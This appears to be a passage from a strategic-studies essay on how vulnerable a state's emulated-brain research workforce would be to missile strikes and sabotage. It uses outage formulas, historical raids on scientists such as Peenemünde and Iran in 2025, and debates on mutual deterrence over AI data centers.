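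With enough money, a data center can be built quickly. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days to turn a disused factory in Memphis into a data center with 100,000 Nvidia chips, enough for five emulations. It saved time by using an existing building and supplementing the grid with gas turbines. A large new campus more often takes about two years, and the usual cause of delay is electricity supply. According to the American Security Project, about 60 percent of the capacity that companies planned to open in 2027 was stalled in May 2026. A large transformer alone can take more than two years to arrive. If burial multiplies the construction time by three to five, a replacement bunker would take six to ten years.

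The fourth premise is therefore true of a state that has to rebuild from nothing, which faces an outage of at least six months and perhaps more than two years. In a country with a large AI industry, the premise is probably false for the most important emulations, which could be working again within weeks if the ministry had prepared the software and legal orders. Recovering the whole workforce would take longer, because the government would have to take over most of several large sites from companies that also support the war.

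### Few costly emulations or millions of cheap ones

The best way to protect a hundred emulations at 28 megawatts each is probably to spread them over about forty existing AI sites in different grid regions, two or three to a site. Eight percent extra hardware, about 160,000 chips, would then be enough to make up for three hits. The ministry could let AI companies use those chips in the meantime, provided they vacate them within hours of being asked. Each site should have its own generators and water, stored spare parts, and enough air defense to stop a handful of drones. Burying all forty sites would cost far too much, so the ministry would do better to bury the mind states and perhaps build one small bunker for the few people whose work can't wait.

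This plan would be hard to carry out in a hurry. Germany waited two years to use its finished plan, and a ministry might be tempted by the same argument about efficiency to keep everyone on one or two campuses until the first missile strike.

Millions of emulations would be practical only if each used very little power. At one kilowatt each, a million would need one gigawatt. If efficiency improves only as fast as memory bandwidth has, emulations that efficient are more than 40 years away. The state could then put 200 emulations in each of 5,000 ordinary buildings, and if an enemy destroyed 500 of the buildings, 90 percent of the emulations would still be running. Armoring the buildings would make little sense, and many could be disguised as supermarkets because each would give off only 200 kilowatts of heat.

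An enemy would then look for something the buildings all shared, as the Allies did when they bombed Germany's railways. The grid is an obvious candidate, but the owner could buy a standard 200-kilowatt diesel generator for every building. A flaw in the software that runs all million emulations would be more dangerous. To guard against that, the owner would have to pay for several independently written versions and run some of the emulations on each.

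## Whether fragility cancels the speed advantage

An outage may last a few weeks if the owner has spare hardware ready, or two years if it has to rebuild. Whether the outage cancels the speed advantage (the fifth premise) depends on the owner's lead, how quickly its emulations get through research, and when the attack comes.

### How long the outage has to last

Suppose a state with an emulation workforce does research *S* times as fast as its rival. Its lead is *L* months, after which the rival will have emulations too, and attacks stop its work for a total of *R* months during that time. The owner works for *L* − *R* months and does as much research as the rival could in *S* × (*L* − *R*) months. The rival does *L* months' worth. They come out equal when

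*S* × (*L* − *R*) = *L*, or *R* = *L* × (1 − 1/*S*).

If a state does research ten times as fast as its rival (*S* = 10) and has a twelve-month lead (*L* = 12), an outage has to last 10.8 months to cancel the advantage. The emulations need only *L*/*S* months of work, in this case 1.2, to match everything the rival does in the year. A six-month outage would halve the state's output and still leave it with five times as much as the rival.

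| Research speed (*S*) | Outage needed to cancel a 12-month lead | Work that equals the rival's year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 9.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 10 | 10.8 months | 5 weeks |
| 100 | 11.9 months | under 4 days |
| 1,000 | the whole year except 9 hours | 9 hours |

The last column also shows how long the attacker has to act. If emulations working at ten times the rival's pace have had five undisturbed weeks, they have already done as much work as the rival does in a year, and an outage lasting for the rest of the lead can't undo that. At a thousand times the rival's pace, the attacker would have to strike on the first day. With a six-month lead, all these figures are halved.

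A later attack can still let the rival catch up once it has emulations of its own. Suppose a strike stops the owner's emulations after six months, when they have done as much research as the rival would do in 60 months. By the end of the year, the rival has done 12 months' worth. It then starts its own emulations, which are equally fast, and needs another 4.8 months to reach 60. The outage again has to last 10.8 months, whenever it starts. But the owner is ahead for almost 17 months, which might be long enough to win the war.

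The attacker can also use many short outages, but at *S* = 10 they must keep the workforce idle 90 percent of the time to cancel the speed advantage. The Allies managed about that at the Leuna oil plant, which averaged 9 percent of its capacity. At 9 percent of capacity, an emulation site working at ten times its rival's pace would do slightly less research than the rival, while one working at a hundred times the pace would still do nine times as much.

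### When part of the workforce keeps running

The formula assumes that an attack stops everybody. If a share *f* of the workforce keeps running during the outage, the outage needed becomes

*R* = *L* × (1 − 1/*S*) / (1 − *f*).

If *f* is larger than 1/*S*, this is longer than the lead, so the rival can't keep level however early it attacks. If an attack disables three of four equal sites, the remaining 25 percent of the workforce still does 2.5 times as much research as the rival at *S* = 10. To keep level with an owner that has forty sites, the rival must disable at least 36 on the first day and keep them disabled for the whole year.

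The share of emulations that can still run after an attack may be smaller than the share of buildings left intact. *AI Sovereignty* models a country's AI capacity as growing until the country runs short of chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers. If 80 percent of an owner's chips survive but only 30 percent of its electricity, it can run only 30 percent of its emulations. But the owner would restart its best researchers first, so those 30 percent might do much more than 30 percent of the useful work.

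Most states would still have human scientists. If the owner's scientists are as productive as the rival's, stopping every emulation slows the owner's research only to the rival's level, so an attack can't put the owner behind. To keep the two sides equal, the attacker would have to stop the emulations on the first day and keep them stopped for the entire lead. The owner would lose this protection if it had let its human laboratories run down because the emulations were so much better.

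### Research takes more than fast thinking

*S* measures finished research, which usually grows much less than thinking speed. Suppose a share *p* of a project's time goes to experiments that nobody can hurry, and the emulations think *s* times as fast as humans. Then

*S* = 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*).

If experiments take up a fifth of the time, even a speedup of 1,000 makes research only five times as fast. A speedup of five, roughly the limit on 2026 hardware, makes it 2.8 times as fast. At that rate, an outage of 7.7 months would cancel a twelve-month lead, and the attacker would have more than four months to start it. The first emulation workforce would therefore be easier to stop in time than a later, faster one, but the attacker would gain less by stopping it.

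The advantage also depends on how many human researchers work in the field. A hundred emulations at a speedup of five do 500 person-years of work a year. If each side also has 5,000 human researchers, the emulations raise their owner's output by a tenth. If each side has only 50 qualified researchers, the emulations multiply their owner's output by eleven. A rival would have most reason to worry about narrow fields in which a few exceptional people do most of the important work.

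Research also has to be turned into weapons. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point about advanced AI in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. A new idea needs engineering, production and training before a military can use it, so he thinks the biggest military gains may go to whoever can make their defense industry more efficient. That requires solving political and organizational problems, which fast thinking may not help with much.

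Production gives the attacker more time. Suppose the emulations design a new missile in five weeks and factories need two years to build it in useful numbers. The attacker then has two years to bomb the factories, which can't be restored from a backup. Software is the main exception. A program that breaks into an enemy's command network needs no factory, and the owner could use it as soon as it was finished.

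Fearon also doubts that any research lead would let one nuclear power conquer another. To disarm an enemy, an attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher at once, using a plan nobody can test beforehand. A perfect missile defense looks harder still, because the enemy can add decoys or smuggle bombs in. If he is right, both sides may overestimate what an emulation workforce could do for its owner. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack anyway.

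### Attacks on human researchers

A state without emulations also has to house its best researchers somewhere, and enemies have attacked such places. On the night of August 17, 1943, Britain sent almost 600 bombers to Peenemünde, the center on the Baltic coast where Germany was developing the V-2 rocket. The main aim was to kill the scientists and engineers, so the first wave targeted their housing estate. It destroyed about three-quarters of the buildings but killed only about 170 of the roughly 4,000 people there, partly because the air raid shelters were good. The dead included Walter Thiel, who was in charge of the rocket's engine, but Wernher von Braun, the technical head of the program, survived. Many bombs fell by mistake on a camp for forced laborers and killed at least 500 of them.

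Estimates of the delay differ widely. According to The National Archives' *Extracts from the account of the raid on Peenemunde*, John Searby, who directed the bombers from above the target, put it at six months and counted 250 dead scientific workers. The Military Intelligence Museum's *1943 Operation Hydra* cites postwar estimates of about two months and attributes the delay to the relocation that followed. Joseph Goebbels wrote of six to eight weeks. The Germans were launching test rockets again after seven weeks, so the lower figures seem more plausible than Searby's, though the raid may have delayed production longer than testing.

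Within days of the raid, Germany decided to move rocket production underground, according to the Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *The Bombing of Peenemünde*. The raid delayed the program but also drove production to a place that was much harder to bomb. An attack that leaves most of an emulation workforce intact could have the same effect on an owner that had put off dispersal to save money.

Israel aimed more precisely in June 2025, when it killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists during a twelve-day war. The Israeli military counted 11 senior scientists, according to Reuters' *Israel killed 30 Iranian security chiefs and 11 nuclear scientists*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* adds others named in the press, for a total of almost 20, and says the attacks also killed many of their relatives. Al Majalla's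 *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* reports that Israel killed nine of the ten most senior scientists in one night.

People disagreed at once about how much this had achieved:

- The Israeli ambassador Joshua Zarka said the deaths had set the program back by "quite a number of years", according to Millennium Post's *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in attack on Iran's nuclear know-how*.
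- Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat quoted by the news agency UNB, expected the program to recover, because the blueprints still exist and younger scientists will work out the rest.
- An Iranian official claimed that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead.

Thirteen months later, former intelligence and security officials told Ynet that Iran still had the expertise to rebuild (*There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program disappear*, 2026). This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the killings, because the same war also destroyed laboratories and centrifuges. Iran has probably lost some knowledge that blueprints can't replace. Nuclear programs depend partly on tacit knowledge, which scientists gain through experience and can't always pass on in written instructions (Agahi, *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, 2026).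 The Institute for Science and International Security also stresses the loss of management experience.

A mind state preserves everything a person knows, including tacit knowledge. If Germany had kept a recent copy of Thiel and a computer to run it on, the rocket program would have lost only his last few days of work in the raid. But human scientists who survive an attack can keep working much more easily than emulations can. They can take their notes to a school or a basement, or go into hiding, as Iran's surviving scientists have. They also don't need 28 megawatts each, so the bombing of a power station would only inconvenience them.

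Fast researchers also lose more work in each hour of outage. The people at Peenemünde lost two months of research in two months without work. A workforce that does research ten times as fast would lose the equivalent of 20 months of their research in the same time. Human and emulated researchers are both vulnerable, and a sensible state would want some of each, since an attack that ruins one group may do little harm to the other.

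In a war for survival, the owner of an emulated weapons laboratory should expect the enemy to be willing to attack it. The political scientist Steven David, quoted in Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025), thinks Germany and Japan would readily have killed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

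The threat of an attack might cancel the speed advantage before a war starts. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from building AI that could dominate it. It couldn't trust the rival's promises, and it would have the means to interfere, because the work needs enormous data centers that are hard to hide. It might start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centers. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

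David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, doubts that such deterrence would work. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that a threat deters only if everyone knows what triggers it and the side making the threat can see when that happens. AI improves gradually, so a state can advance in steps each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks suggests, as an example of a trigger, a fleet of AIs doing all the research on their successors, but that comes so late that there might be little time left to respond.

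Abecassis also expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers whose training run has been corrupted can go back to the last good version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In war games he has taken part in, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept working, but more slowly. He thinks the threat of delay is too weak to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world. An effective threat would have to include attacks on other targets, which would carry a much greater danger of war.

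Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also point to the danger of retaliation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on an American data center would be an even greater provocation. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. An attacker could try covert sabotage instead, but Mueller notes that attacks small enough to conceal may do less damage.

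In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most forecasts give rivals months or years to respond. They also deny that a trigger has to be exact, since nobody knows precisely which cyberattack would bring American nuclear retaliation, and no state has tried to find out. Even a threat that fails to stop a project can slow it, because the owner must spend money and effort on protection. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by preemption, which don't depend on Iran attacking first.

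In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would attack hard enough to delay the American project by six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These figures are his own judgments, but they show that someone can think each step likely and still doubt that all three will happen.

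### Which of these arguments apply to emulations

Emulation gives rivals a clearer trigger for an attack than AI does, at least at first. The first human emulation either works or it doesn't, and it would follow years of scanning and neuroscience that many people would know about. After that, the owner can add copies gradually, and a rival that would never accept a hundred emulated weapons designers may find it hard to go to war over each additional one.

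Late detection is a more serious problem. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that mutual sabotage is stable only if states can detect and answer a dangerous project faster than it can break out. To prevent an advantage from emulations, a rival must attack within *L*/*S*, or five weeks in the standard example. The rival can watch a gigawatt campus go up over two years, but it can't see from outside when emulations begin to work there. If it waits for proof, it may lose most of those five weeks. If it strikes during construction, it may start a war by destroying an ordinary AI data center.

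The argument about recovery applies only partly to emulations. An emulation's owner, like an AI developer, can restore an earlier copy. But once an AI company has trained a model, it can run a copy on 8 to 16 chips almost anywhere, so bombing the training site no longer prevents the model's use. An emulation on 2026 hardware needs about 20,000 chips for as long as it runs, so a rival that missed the first opportunity to attack can still interrupt its work later. If emulations come to need as few chips as AI models, this difference disappears.

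Retaliation is as much of a danger here as with AI, and perhaps more. A government that regards its emulations as citizens could treat a strike on a remote campus as the killing of a hundred of its people, even if it restarts them all from backups. It could not deter the attack just by threatening to destroy the rival's own emulation site, since a state that is behind may not have one. Mueller compares such an exchange to giving up a rook for the opponent's queen. The government would have to threaten something else the rival valued, and the rival might doubt that the government would go that far.

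*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, shows how strongly the fear of retaliation can restrain an attacker. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the value of success is greater than

(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of trying. With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, success must be worth about 12 if the strike has a 90 percent chance of working, and 910 if it has a 10 percent chance. The paper argues that a race for advanced AI lacks this restraint, because the loser would have no means of striking back.

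If Fearon is right, that doesn't apply to emulations, whose owner would be ahead in weapons research but unable to disarm a nuclear rival. The rival could safely wait. Even a completely successful attack on the data center would leave the owner's missiles untouched, so the attacker would risk retaliation. Between two nuclear powers at peace, this is probably the best protection an emulation site has.

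Deterrence is much weaker once a war has begun. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that governments regarded missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable, but Iran and Ukraine have since carried out such strikes. Russia's thousands of nuclear weapons did not deter Ukraine, which has none, but by then the two countries had been at war for more than four years and Russia had struck Ukrainian data centers first.

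A rival may also have less to fear from emulations than from superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about AI that quickly designs better AI, and about losing control of the result. If people can make only limited tweaks to an emulated brain, as Hanson expects, emulations would not improve themselves nearly that fast. A government facing a rival's emulations would then be less likely to expect total defeat, the first step in Delaney's chain. Lowering that step's probability from 70 to 35 percent, with the others unchanged, would reduce the total to about 13 percent.

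A rival might also prefer theft to sabotage. Mueller suggests that China could let the United States develop advanced AI first, steal what it needed, and try to use the technology better. Similarly, a rival with good spies and enough chips would have a strong reason to leave an emulation campus standing until it had stolen a mind state.

### Emulations that work on their own defenses

An owner could put some of its fast researchers to work on protecting the site. In the standard example, with *S* = 10 and a twelve-month lead, suppose attacks would cause six months of outage. The owner would get 60 months' worth of the rival's research. If a tenth of the workforce moves to defense and cuts the outage to three months, the others produce

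10 × 0.9 × (12 − 3) = 81 months' worth.

The change is worthwhile if it shortens the outage by more than 20 days. A single spare transformer in the right place can save months, so a tenth of the workforce looks like a small amount to commit.

Emulations could help most with software. They could search their own systems for flaws, look for signs of tampering, and prepare the programs needed to move to other types of chip. If they found a way to halve the memory each of them needs, the same spare hardware would restart twice as many. The owner could deploy these improvements within hours. At a speedup of five, a team that started on Monday would have had more than a month of subjective time by the following Monday.

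Emulations could design better interceptors and cooling systems, but factories and building crews would have to make them at ordinary speed. The emulations' advantage is smallest in the first weeks, when they have had little time to work and an attack would do the most harm. As Mueller notes, a defense that leaves some weak points open may be of little use, because the enemy can choose where to strike.

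Better defenses might even bring on a missile attack. Barnett and Scher ask whether states would run out of ways to sabotage each other as they improved their security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI-assisted surveillance made covert sabotage impossible, states could threaten each other only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. A rival that expected to lose its other options might use them first. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation of hostile intent.

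Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, as nuclear forces were built to do in the Cold War, so that nobody gains much by attacking first. Another RAND analysis suggests that even modest advantages in resilience could let a country that falls behind early pull ahead later. In the outage model, this happens when the rival's emulations keep running after the owner's have stopped.

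The disagreement may depend partly on what the owner builds. Backups and spare hardware give it no new way to attack anyone, and it can add them without causing much alarm. But if it spends six years building a bunker, the rival will know when its own chance to attack will end. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint. For emulations, restraint might mean limiting how many work for weapons laboratories. Inspectors would then need to see what the chips were running, which few defense ministries would allow.

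An owner that relies on its emulations to work out their own protection would be starting that work at the most dangerous time. Human engineers can instead put the main protections in place before the first emulation begins work. The emulations could then spend their early weeks looking for what the engineers missed.
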